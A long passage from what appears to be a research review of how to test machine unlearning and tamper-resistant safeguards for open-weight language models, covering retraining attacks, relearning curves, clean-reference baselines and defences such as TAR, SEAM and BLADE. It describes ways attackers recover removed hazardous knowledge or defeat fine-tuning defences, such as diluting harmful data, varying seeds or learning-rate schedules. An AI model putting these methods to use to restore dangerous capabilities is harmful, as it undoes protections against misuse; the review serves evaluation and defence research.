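The weakest attack meets both parts of the rule, since 11.7 is above 10 and 49.7 is above 30, so SEAM appears to fail by its own pass mark. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe SEAM as effective, and it does have a large advantage over the undefended model in this experiment. If the general score may fall by at most 10% from the original, it must stay at or above 46.4. Two of the attacks on SEAM meet that requirement, and the higher of their harmfulness scores is 11.7. All five attacks on the undefended model meet it, and their highest harmfulness score is 79.6.

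A real attacker would look for ways to avoid the collapse. One simple way is to mix harmful examples with harmless ones, so that training keeps repairing general ability. Wang and colleagues tested this with up to 20% harmful examples. At 20%, SEAM's general score was 50.8, almost unchanged, and its harmfulness score was 9.5, just below the threshold, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. SEAM still held up well, but not because the model collapsed. Its harmfulness score was 4.0 with no harmful examples in the mix, so the score had more than doubled with no real loss of general ability. Wang and colleagues tried a few other adaptive attacks, but left to future work those that pursue specific harmful tasks while preserving general ability, which are the attacks a capped search is designed to find.

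Hossain and colleagues ran such a search against a related defence, SDD, which aims to make a model's answers worse as someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. This is a reason to be cautious about results from a defence's own developers, though it doesn't show that SEAM or *CTRAP* would fail too, because they work differently. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result from outside testers was several hundred.

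A defence that makes a model collapse when retrained may protect against misuse without removing anything from the weights. If the attacked model produces nonsense, you can't tell from its output what the weights contained beforehand. The test is then inconclusive for someone checking whether unlearning removed a person's data or a copyrighted book.

### What a cap can miss

Testers who set a cap assume that the attacker wants a generally capable model, but some attackers don't. Someone who wants a list of names or the text of one book doesn't need the model to do mathematics. They could also take the recovered facts from the damaged model and use an ordinary model for everything else. For such an attacker, the heavy attack in the invented example is the best of the three, and both caps exclude it. A tester concerned about these attackers should require only the abilities that the attacker's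 task needs, such as writing readable sentences.

The choice of general benchmark can also distort the result, because an average over many subjects can hide severe damage in one of them. MMLU includes virology and computer security, which are close to the subjects that models unlearn in WMDP. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* therefore scores these two subjects and college biology separately. Unlearning had hardly changed three of the attacked versions of Llama 3.1, and before the attack these three answered 79 to 82 of 100 computer security questions correctly. The RMU model answered 58 and the Adaptive-RMU model only 32, although their general scores were 98% and 93% of the original model's.

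If those neighbouring subjects stay in the general score, they can bias it in both directions. Some of the questions may require the knowledge that the treatment should remove, so successful forgetting would count as damage. During the attack, gains on the same questions can offset damage elsewhere, which could let an attack meet a cap that it would otherwise miss. On a small sample of computer security questions, for example, the attack raised the Adaptive-RMU model's score from 30% to 75%. Reporting the neighbouring subjects separately avoids both problems.

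Multiple-choice benchmarks may also fail to show that a model has stopped writing properly. In the same study, gradient ascent left the general score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 81.8%, slightly above the original's 80.7%, but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text about tenfold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. Gradient difference raised perplexity about 29-fold, with a general score of 82.1%. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal this damage because a model can still rank the listed options correctly after it has become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

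Tests that require the model to write its answer detect more of this damage, but a model can also lose marks on them because of formatting. On MMLU-Pro, the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its responses, often writing out the text of an option instead, and the automatic marking program counted these as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the responses, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%. The other published defended models still scored far higher, at 40% or more, so most of TAR's loss was real. Across all the models checked this way, the two marking methods agreed 98.4% of the time.

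Hossain and colleagues use one general benchmark, MMLU-Pro, to represent many abilities. To justify this, they report that when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports excluding models that fail the cap, but it doesn't show that models that pass have kept their other abilities, which testers also need to know.

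Sampling error can also affect which attacks pass. Hossain and colleagues use 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. For a model that scores 45%, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, nearly as large as the 4.5-point drop that a 10% cap allows. Giving both models the same questions removes part of the error, but a search over 40 combinations of settings still gives harmful models many chances to meet the cap by luck. The tester can check for this by scoring the chosen model again on new questions.

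### When to report the whole trade-off

A tester can report the best target score at every level of general loss instead of choosing one cap. In the invented example, the best score is 45 for any cap between 3.3% and 6.7%, then 60 up to 31.7%, and 63 beyond that. The curve shows that the medium attack gains 15 points for a small extra loss of general ability, and that the heavy attack gains only 3 more for a much larger loss. A tester who used only the 5% cap would report 45 and omit the attack that reached 60 with a general score just one point too low.

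The curve matters most when the choice of cap could change the conclusion. Suppose attacks on a second treated model give target and general scores of 50/58, 52/56 and 55/41. Under a 5% cap, the best target score is 45 for the first model and 50 for the second, so the first looks more robust. Under a 10% cap, the scores are 60 and 52, so the second does. Each ranking is correct, but only for attackers who set that limit on damage. The curve is also more informative for defences that cause collapse, because it shows how much general ability an attacker must give up for each gain in the target score.

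To draw a good curve, the tester should repeat the search at several caps, which takes more computation. A single search for the best result under a 10% cap may spend little time on gentler attacks, so a curve plotted from it would underestimate what those attacks could achieve. Hossain and colleagues take a step toward such a curve by reporting average results at 10%, at 20% and without a cap.

One cap may be enough to compare many models and attacks if the ranking stays the same under nearby caps. The tester should choose the cap before seeing the results, because a cap chosen afterwards can favour almost any method whose curve crosses another's.

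## What does retraining on the forgotten data itself show?

The most direct retraining attack trains the treated model on the forget set again. No other data suits an attacker better, so a safeguard that survives this attack has passed a hard test. But the forget set contains the answers, so even a model that never knew them would learn them. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that any of the knowledge survived the treatment. Comparing how quickly the score rises in the treated model and in a clean reference gives better evidence.

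### Relearning time

To measure relearning time, a tester picks a target score, trains the treated model on the forget set, and scores it every few steps. The relearning time is the number of steps the model needs to reach the target. The tester repeats this with the clean reference, using the same data and the same search over settings. If the treated model needs t steps and the clean reference needs c, the treated model has saved a fraction 1 − t/c of the training. Ebbinghaus calculated savings the same way, but his baseline was his own first learning rather than that of a second model.

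The scores during retraining form a learning curve, which is more informative than the relearning time alone. In this invented example, a clean reference model and three treated models train on the same forgotten questions.

| Training steps | Clean reference | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| 10 | 36% | 62% | 36% | 26% |
| 20 | 45% | 78% | 46% | 27% |
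| 40 | 62% | 88% | 61% | 29% |
| 80 | 82% | 93% | 83% | 35% |
| 160 | 94% | 95% | 94% | 55% |

Interpolating between the table's rows gives about 24 steps for model A to reach 80% and about 76 for the clean reference, a saving of 68%. The two models had the same score before training and are only a point apart after 160 steps, so a tester who looked only at those scores would miss the difference. The tester would also report that models A and B had both "recovered" to about 95%, although model B learned no faster than a model that had never seen the material.

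The percentage of steps saved depends on the target. Model A saves 75% of the steps with a target of 60%, and 58% with a target of 90%. Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose one target.

A treated model may relearn quickly for reasons other than memory. The treatment may have left its weights in a state that lets it learn anything quickly, or it may know the question format better than the clean reference does. To check, the tester can teach both models new facts of the same kind that neither has seen, such as the lives of newly invented authors. If the treated model learns those faster too, at least part of its advantage on the forget set doesn't come from memory.

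Removal of the facts can't explain model C's result. A model that has completely lost the facts is in the same position as the clean reference, so it should need about as many steps to learn them. If a model needs far more, something is obstructing its training, and its weights may still contain the facts.

### How few examples are enough?

Limited-sample relearning varies the number of examples instead of the number of steps. The tester trains the model on a few examples from the forget set for a fixed number of passes, then scores it on the whole forget set or, better, on the examples left out of training. Repeating this with larger samples shows roughly how much data an attacker needs.

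Retraining on a small sample limits how much the model can learn from the attack itself. If the forget set has 500 questions and the attacker trains on 10, memorising those 10 adds at most 2 percentage points to the score on all 500. Training on 100 could add up to 20 points through memorisation. Any further rise must come from knowledge the model already had, from connections between the questions, or from practice with the format. A clean reference trained on the same examples will also benefit from the connections and the practice, so the tester can subtract their effect.

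*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an extreme case from a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues. A model treated with RMU scored 29.9% on the biology questions in WMDP. After training on five examples, none of them from the forget set, it scored 62.4%, two points below the original model. Five examples can't teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

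The format of the examples matters too. Feng and colleagues used NPO to make one model unlearn the biology material from multiple-choice questions, and RMU to make another unlearn it from plain documents. They then retrained each model on retain-set data in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may therefore need more data than a tester who does. A tester who tries only one format may overestimate how well the model has forgotten.

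### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues mainly object that many unlearning tests put new information into the model, which makes it hard to tell what the model already knew. They demonstrated the problem on Phi-1.5, a small language model that came out before TOFU and so couldn't have seen its fictitious authors. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors, its accuracy on other questions about them rose significantly. A tester who saw the same rise in a treated model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

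It isn't clear what Phi-1.5 learned. Feng and colleagues say it learned spurious correlations in TOFU, because the training and test questions concern different people. But their set has ten questions on each of 200 authors, so this is true only if all ten questions about an author are on the same side of the split. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add. They admit that their ways of measuring it are rough. One is to count bits. The answer to a four-option question carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the answers to 400 such questions carry 800 bits. Training on all 400 supplies all 800 bits, so even a perfect score afterwards could come from new learning. Training on 10 supplies 20 bits, far too few to specify the other 390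 answers.

Feng and colleagues did a similar calculation for an attack that changes only the prompt. Łucki and colleagues had put 100 optimised tokens in front of each question. With these tokens, a treated model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 biology questions correctly. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits.

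So the prompt had room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contained them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so any information about the rest could only have come from the models used in the optimisation. Feng and colleagues tested whether a prompt can pick up information this way. They overfitted the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to the biology questions, optimised a prompt on that model using seven of them, and gave the prompt to the ordinary Llama. The ordinary model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried over information from the overfitted model, or it may have helped the ordinary model use information it already had.

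Counting the attack's capacity doesn't help with fine-tuning, because even a small LoRA correction could store the answers to any of these tests many times over. Any useful limit has to apply to the training data.

The same attack can also appear to succeed or fail depending on how answers are scored. When Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, the treated models mostly regained the original model's accuracy after fine-tuning. The models did not show the same recovery when scored by the probabilities of the answers' text, particularly those treated with NPO.

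Feng and colleagues tested only a few unlearning methods. They present their results as proof that the flaws exist and don't estimate how common they are, so the results don't show that most published recoveries are artefacts. The recovery from five examples is very hard to explain as new learning. Their criticism is most serious for attacks that train on the entire forget set and never run the same training on a clean reference.

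### Image classifiers with a proper baseline

The cleanest evidence so far comes from models small enough to train again from scratch. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studied image classifiers. Its main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 photographs of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, and the clean reference was a model trained from scratch on everything else.

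The experiment used unusual photographs because a classifier that has seen thousands of other aeroplanes will recognise an ordinary one whether or not it was in the training data. The clean reference scores almost perfectly on ordinary photographs, so they can't show whether a model has forgotten them. On the unusual ones, the clean reference scored slightly under 50%.

In the attack, Siddiqui and colleagues trained each model for ten passes over the retain set together with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs. They then tested every model on the same set of forgotten photographs, none of which were in the attack data. Several unlearning methods had brought accuracy down to around 50%, close to the clean reference. After the attack it was nearly 100%, even when the attack data included no forgotten photographs. These methods included SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget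 set away from the original model's; circuit breakers, which do something similar to its internal activations; and random relabelling.

The clean reference's accuracy barely changed when the attack used no forgotten photographs. It improved slightly with 10 and 100, probably because the forgotten photographs were all labelled as aeroplanes, and training on some of them makes a model more likely to give other odd pictures the same label. In a second version of the experiment, the forget set contained 500 unusual photographs from all ten classes. The clean reference didn't improve even with 100 forgotten examples, while many treated models again reached nearly 100%.

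This is about as clear as such evidence gets, because the attack used no forgotten photographs that could have taught the model their labels directly, and the clean reference rules out the possibility that the other photographs taught the model to classify the forgotten ones. The result held for a larger network and for two other image collections. But the models are tiny compared with language models, and labels for individual photographs are much easier to separate from the rest of the training data than, say, knowledge of biology. The experiment proves that unlearning can leave almost all the forgotten information in a model that appears to match a clean reference, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

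Siddiqui and colleagues also found that a method's resistance depended on how far it had moved the weights from their original values, with the methods that failed worst having moved them least. One of the most resistant methods simply adds random noise to every weight and then trains the model on the retain set to repair the damage. Another rewards distance from the original weights. Both were much harder to reverse than the existing methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

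### One pass over the forget set

*BLADE*, an unlearning method from 2026, does well in its developers' tests with paraphrased questions, jailbreaks and adversarial prompts, but not in their retraining attack. The attack retrains the model for one pass over the 40, 200 or 400 forgotten question-answer pairs from TOFU. The developers ran the attack on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and compared BLADE with PDU, the strongest competing method in most of their TOFU tests.

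Each model's score is the harmonic mean of three numbers: its general usefulness, 1 minus the probability it gives to the forgotten answers, and 1 minus the overlap between its responses and those answers. The score is low if any of the three is low. After the attack, BLADE's score fell by 69% on average and PDU's by 61%.

BLADE averaged about 0.82 before the attack, so a 69% fall leaves it at roughly 0.25. On the smaller model and the smallest forget set, SimNPO, a much weaker method, scored 0.24 without any attack, and still gave the supposedly forgotten answers an average probability of 86%. The attack may therefore have brought back nearly everything, but a loss of general usefulness would also lower the score, and we can't tell the two apart from the average alone.

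It also does not distinguish recovery from new learning. TOFU includes a clean reference model, and the developers report its score before any attack, but they did not retrain that model on the forget set. One pass over the questions and answers would have taught it something too. The comparison between 69% and 61% is also unreliable, because it comes from a single random seed and a method that starts with a higher score can lose more.

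Before any retraining, the clean reference, which never saw the data, gave the right answers an average probability of 17% on the smaller model and the smallest forget set. It could do this because a model can guess part of an answer from the question. BLADE scored better, at 0.2%, which suggests that it suppresses the answers further than ignorance of the data would explain.

BLADE's design is better evidence than the retraining attack about whether the method removes anything. BLADE trains only LoRA adapters, and its developers mention as an advantage that switching them off restores the original model. The original weights must therefore still contain the answers. Anyone releasing the model could merge the adapters into the weights so that nobody could switch them off, but this would add only a small correction to weights that once held everything. The developers list vulnerability to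 retraining as a limitation. They think the method pushes the model just far enough to hide the forgotten tokens, without a safety margin.

### Training a model to resist retraining

If ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse, a developer can try to train for resistance directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, TAR. It starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning and then rehearses attacks on it. In each of 750 rounds, it runs simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measures how well they worked, and adjusts the weights from before the attacks so that the next ones work less well. Written as a formula, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

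λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here L_TR is low when the attacked model is still uncertain about forget-set text, and L_retain is low when the model before the attack still works normally on other text. The λs set the relative weight of the two terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and average accuracy after them. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to each topic, first for the undefended model and then for the TAR model before any attack.

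| Subject | Undefended | RMU | TAR | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This is a large improvement over RMU, but it greatly reduces general ability. The biosecurity model lost 19% of its general score, so it would exceed the 5% limit that Deeb and Roger set for treatments.

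The averages can also hide a successful attack, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. An average of 35.2% could mean that all 26 attacks worked slightly, or that about four restored the score completely and the rest did nothing. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR withstood nearly all the attacks but was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unusual learning rates. They had also added some of the attacks after finding that they broke earlier versions of the method. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it makes the final list of attacks a less independent test.

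Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They also re-examined RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was claimed to resist. The original RepNoise test used the training data in a fixed order and had no other randomness, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times. They found that changing the random seed alone could make either defence fail.

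For TAR, they used six attacks of 1,000 steps each, four from the original tests and two with a different learning-rate schedule. They report that small changes to the schedule, the training software or the wording of the test prompt can make such defences much less effective. TAR's developers claimed at the time that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps and 28 attacks, but have reduced this to hundreds of steps and 26 attacks in the current version of their paper.

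More recent results for TAR are also unfavourable. Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to their image classifiers after a first round of unlearning, and it added no resistance to any of the three methods they combined it with. TAR's developers designed it for language models, which may partly explain this result. On language models, Hossain and colleagues found in 2026 that TAR reduced harmfulness only slightly and greatly reduced general ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes a broader case against defences of this type.

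### Removed, or just hard to train?

If TAR had survived all of these tests, it would be a useful safeguard, but the model would not necessarily have forgotten its biology. TAR rewards the model for staying uncertain after fine-tuning, which doesn't require removing the facts from the weights. The model could meet that goal by making fine-tuning ineffective.

Tamirisa and colleagues saw something like this while developing the method. They first trained the model to make the simulated attacker's error as large as possible. The error rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then quickly fell, so the model had learned to do little more than disrupt the start of the attack. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model held the attacker back for the whole simulated run. That is a much better defence, but they trained both versions to hinder an attacker, and the facts could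 still be in the weights even if the model resists the attack for longer.

A clean reference, meaning a similar model with no training on the subject, could help settle the question. TAR's biosecurity score averaged 35.2% after the attacks. If the reference also reached about 35% after the same attacks, TAR's result would be consistent with removal. If the reference reached 45%, TAR, like model C in the invented example, would be learning more slowly than the reference, and obstruction would be the better explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues compared their results with the undefended model and with guessing, so their tests can't distinguish these cases.

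Without a clean reference, a tester can still check for obstruction, for example by teaching the treated model harmless new facts in the same field and seeing whether it learns them at a normal speed. If it doesn't, its failure to relearn the old facts is poor evidence that they were removed. Changing the optimiser, lengthening the warm-up or adding a little noise to the weights before training may also get past an obstruction, and none of these changes would restore facts that are really gone. Defences that make a model collapse under fine-tuning are an extreme form of obstruction, because they prevent the attack from producing any interpretable result.

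### Leaving the data out

The most obvious way to keep a model ignorant of something is never to train it on the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this for open-weight language models by filtering the pretraining data. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* compares safeguards by how many steps of adversarial fine-tuning they withstand. By that measure, refusal training fails within a few steps and TAR lasts for hundreds, and the post calls *Deep Ignorance* the biggest leap so far.

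Filtering the training data changes what a retraining attack measures. To the extent that the filter worked, the model has no old knowledge to recover, so it is itself a clean reference. If it learns the material slowly, that is probably because the attacker has to teach it from the beginning. An unlearned model may learn just as slowly because of an obstruction that a later attacker could get around.

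Filtering still has limits. A filter will miss some documents, and a model can infer some of the missing information from the remaining data, as Fazel and colleagues' clean reference did with deleted facts in a knowledge graph. An attacker with enough of the missing text can also train the model on it, and the model will learn it no more slowly than any other model new to the material. Filtering also doesn't help existing models unless their developers pretrain them again.

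Distillation after unlearning is a possible compromise. The developer first makes the model stop showing the unwanted knowledge, then trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. The old weights may still contain the facts, but the new network learns only from the outputs. If those reveal nothing about the facts, a retraining attack on the new network should look like learning them for the first time.

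That condition is stricter than it sounds because outputs can contain more than visible answers. When the new network learns from the probabilities of every possible token, it could pick up a slight preference for the right birth year even if the treated model never wrote that year. Comparing its learning curve with that of a clean reference can again test for this. Training a new network also takes far more computation than fine-tuning an old one, though a developer may be able to use a smaller network or fewer tokens than in the original pretraining.

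### What a failed attack covers

One successful attack, with a good baseline, is enough to show that a treatment left something behind, but a failed attack is evidence only about the attacks that the tester ran. Qi and colleagues want developers of AI safeguards to limit their claims in the way that safe certifications do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

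A claim that a model withstands retraining needs to state the attack budget, along with details such as the data format, the learning-rate schedule and whether the attacker updated all the weights or used LoRA. "The model resists fine-tuning" leaves all of this out, whereas other researchers can check and try to beat a result such as "Six attacks of 1,000 steps on forget-set documents left the score below 35%."

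Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to others either. Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, has sometimes restored unlearned knowledge in language models. When Siddiqui and colleagues tried it on their image classifiers, accuracy on the forgotten photographs didn't change until the rounding became so coarse that the models broke down. A tester who tried only quantisation would have approved SCRUB, even though fine-tuning brought back nearly everything it had hidden. A model that resists fine-tuning may likewise be vulnerable to other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises research on open-weight safeguards for concentrating on fine-tuning when people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

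Even a precisely described attack needs to be repeated with different random seeds. If it succeeds with one seed in five, a single run will fail 80% of the time, and five runs will all fail 33% of the time. After five failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying new seeds until the computing budget runs out.

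## Do facts the attacker never saw come back?

An attacker who retrains a model on forgotten facts may teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V. The attacker trains the treated model on T, and the tester scores it on V. If nothing in T helps guess the facts in V, correct answers on V must come from information already in the weights. They call this attack retraining on T, or RTT.

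For facts learned in pretraining, most of the lost accuracy came back under every unlearning method tested. For invented facts added by fine-tuning, two of the three methods resisted the attack. Later tests have repeated the first result and complicated the second, and a few newer methods resist the attack much better.

### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger's example of removal is the founding date of the World Health Organization, which is 1948 but could easily have been 1949. Let the random variable Y be the correct year and θ the weights after pretraining. An unlearning method U turns θ into new weights, U(θ). The method removes the answer if and only if

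I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If it is zero, even someone who could read the treated weights perfectly would have to guess between the two years. The weights may still vary between training runs because training involves chance, but that variation can't depend on the year.

This definition works only for answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge. Even after unlearning the World Health Organization's founding date, a model can infer from what the organization is that it didn't exist a million years ago.

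An attack can show that the mutual information is above zero, but not that it is zero. Suppose an attacker answers many questions like this one, each with two equally likely answers, and gets 90% right. By a standard result in information theory, the weights must contain at least 0.53 bits about the average answer, out of a possible 1 bit. If the attacker does no better than guessing, the information may be gone, or the attacker may have failed to find it.

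Deeb and Roger therefore describe the test as a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer looks for the unlearning method

U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[ Accuracy on V of Attack_T( U_{T∪V}(θ) ) ]

In the innermost step, the developer applies U to T and V together. The attacker then receives the resulting weights and the facts in T, and the tester measures accuracy on V. E averages that accuracy over random splits of the facts. The attacker chooses the attack that scores highest, and the developer wants the method that keeps that score as low as possible. RTT is one of the available attacks, so the best attack scores at least as high as RTT.

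### Keeping T from giving away V

The facts in T and V must be independent. In practice, this means that if a model never learned either group, training it on T shouldn't improve its score on V. Deeb and Roger built four datasets to meet this requirement.

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980.
- The MMLU dataset sorts that benchmark's subjects into ten categories with little in common. Four categories form T, one forms V, and the other five are the retain set.
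- WMDP-Deduped is a filtered version of the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The original 3,260 questions included near-copies, such as two about the same program in a 2014 Jeep. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions by keyword and similar questions by an automatic comparison of the text, then checked the closest remaining pairs by hand. They kept only 785 questions and admit that most of those they discarded were probably not duplicates.
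- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. The model had to learn these by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them.

Each group had 157 questions. The attacker trained on four groups, or 628 questions, and the tester used the fifth. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers. The last of these trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. The main results include only treated models that had lost at most 5% of their retain accuracy, to avoid mistaking general damage to a model for forgetting.

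Deeb and Roger could check independence directly only for the birthdays, where the clean reference never scored above 31.2% on V. For the other datasets they had no model that lacked the facts, so independence depends on how well they selected the questions.

Selection can fail in ways that are hard to see, as in the experiment with invented authors by Feng and colleagues. The answer options can also leak information. If the question writer usually chose wrong years on both sides of the right one, training on T could teach a model to pick a year in the middle. A cue like that might add several points to a score on Years, but it would be much less likely to restore most of the original model's accuracy on hundreds of unrelated dates.

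### Pretrained facts return

RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts more than training on random incorrect answers did. The recovery rate compares the treated model's accuracy with the original model's after both undergo RTT. It was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets of pretrained facts.

Guessing accounts for part of the 88% recovery rate, but not enough to change the conclusion. For example, if the original model scored 65% after the attack, the treated model would score about 57%. Guessing would give 25%, so the treated model would be about 80% of the way from guessing to the original's score.

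The methods might have removed more if they hadn't needed to protect the model's other knowledge, so Deeb and Roger tested stronger unlearning. They strengthened RMU on Years until retain accuracy fell to 25%, about chance for four-option questions. Accuracy on the forgotten dates still returned to a high level after RTT, so the dates that came back must have survived the unlearning. The attack often worked even when they dropped the protection of retained knowledge altogether.

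Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, also found that further unlearning doesn't necessarily help. A model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can level off at chance while the probability that it would write the harmful answer keeps falling. They take this as a sign that unlearning is continuing but isn't robust.

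To check whether they had applied RMU badly, Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, that RMU's developers had treated and released. The attack recovered most of the lost accuracy there too.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. A model that retains none of the birthdays would have a rate of about 32%, so the attack recovered almost nothing from the models treated with those two methods.

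Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model relatively superficially, so later training can reverse it more easily than it can reverse pretraining. If so, testing on invented facts, which a model learns through fine-tuning, may make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on facts from pretraining. They therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts, though they had only one dataset of fine-tuned facts to compare.

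In an earlier version of the paper, Deeb and Roger reported the opposite result, that RTT recovered the birthdays as well. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and they found that a few names in the dataset appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment, the attack no longer recovered most of the information after gradient difference or random incorrect answers. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates should matter so much, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from the corrected result.

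### Could the attack miss hidden birthdays?

A failed attack is evidence that the facts were removed only if the attack would have recovered them had they still been there. Deeb and Roger were particularly concerned about how selectively a model withholds facts. A model could learn not to give any birthdays, which training on some birthdays would easily undo. But if it learned to withhold only particular people's birthdays, training on some of those people might do little to recover the birthdays of the others.

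Their layer-freezing experiment tested the second possibility. The retain set also consisted of invented people and their birthdays, so the model had to distinguish between individuals. The unlearning worked only after a long search over settings, and even the best settings took repeated attempts. RTT brought accuracy back from 35% to 83% without repeated attempts.

This also helps to interpret the low recovery rates on Random Birthdays. Both experiments used gradient difference for unlearning. RTT recovered most of the facts when half the layers were frozen and the facts had to survive, but almost none when gradient difference could change the whole model. This makes it more plausible that the birthdays were really gone, though the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different retain data and training settings.

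A model that is hard to fine-tune can also obstruct the attack. Deeb and Roger tested this with a model from RepNoise's developers, and divided the developers' dataset into groups with little shared information. They tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than in their other tests. With the right settings, the attacked model did as well as the original after fine-tuning. They didn't test TAR, citing its known weakness against LoRA-style fine-tuning.

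### What RTT can get wrong

Deeb and Roger chose the best pass in each run, and then the best learning rate, using the same questions they used to report the result. An attacker couldn't do this without knowing the answers in V.

Luck alone can raise a low score by several points under this procedure. On 157 questions, the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the measurements were independent, choosing the best ones this way would raise the expected result from 25% to about 31%, almost exactly what the clean reference scored. Successive passes in the same run tend to give similar scores, so the real effect is probably smaller. The effect is too small to explain the recovery of pretrained facts, but it matters when a tester is deciding whether a model at 30% retains anything. Choosing the settings on one held-out group and reporting the score on another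 would solve the problem.

The attack could also fail if each fact were hidden in its own way. Deeb and Roger give the example of an unlearning method that hides different facts in different parts of the network, such as different layers. Undoing the changes for T would then leave those for V in place. Their person-by-person experiment doesn't rule this out, because it hid all the birthdays by changing the same half of the model. In principle, a developer could also train a model to reveal facts only after a secret password, and an attacker who didn't know the password might never find them.

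RTT can't test skills such as coding at all, because they don't divide into an independent T and V.

Deeb and Roger limited how much damage unlearning could do, but they don't report general scores after RTT. Their results therefore show that the information was in the weights, but not whether an attacker would end up with a generally useful model.

### Do the results hold for other models and methods?

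Xiao and colleagues repeated RTT in 2026 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using Years and smaller selections of the WMDP questions. They tested both older and newer unlearning methods. Their scores are the average probability the model gives to the correct option, not the share of questions it gets right. For each method, the table shows the scores after unlearning and after RTT. It also shows the lowest general score among the three models treated with that method, measured before the attack.

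| Method | Years | Biology | Cybersecurity | Lowest MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not attacked | 68.4% | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1% → 64.0% | 29.0% → 69.0% | 25.1% → 57.0% | 56.1% |
| NPO | 27.9% → 63.4% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 23.9% → 57.1% | 51.9% |
| RMU | 33.0% → 64.3% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% → 51.5% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 58.7% |
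| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7% → 39.4% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 30.9% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 63.8% |

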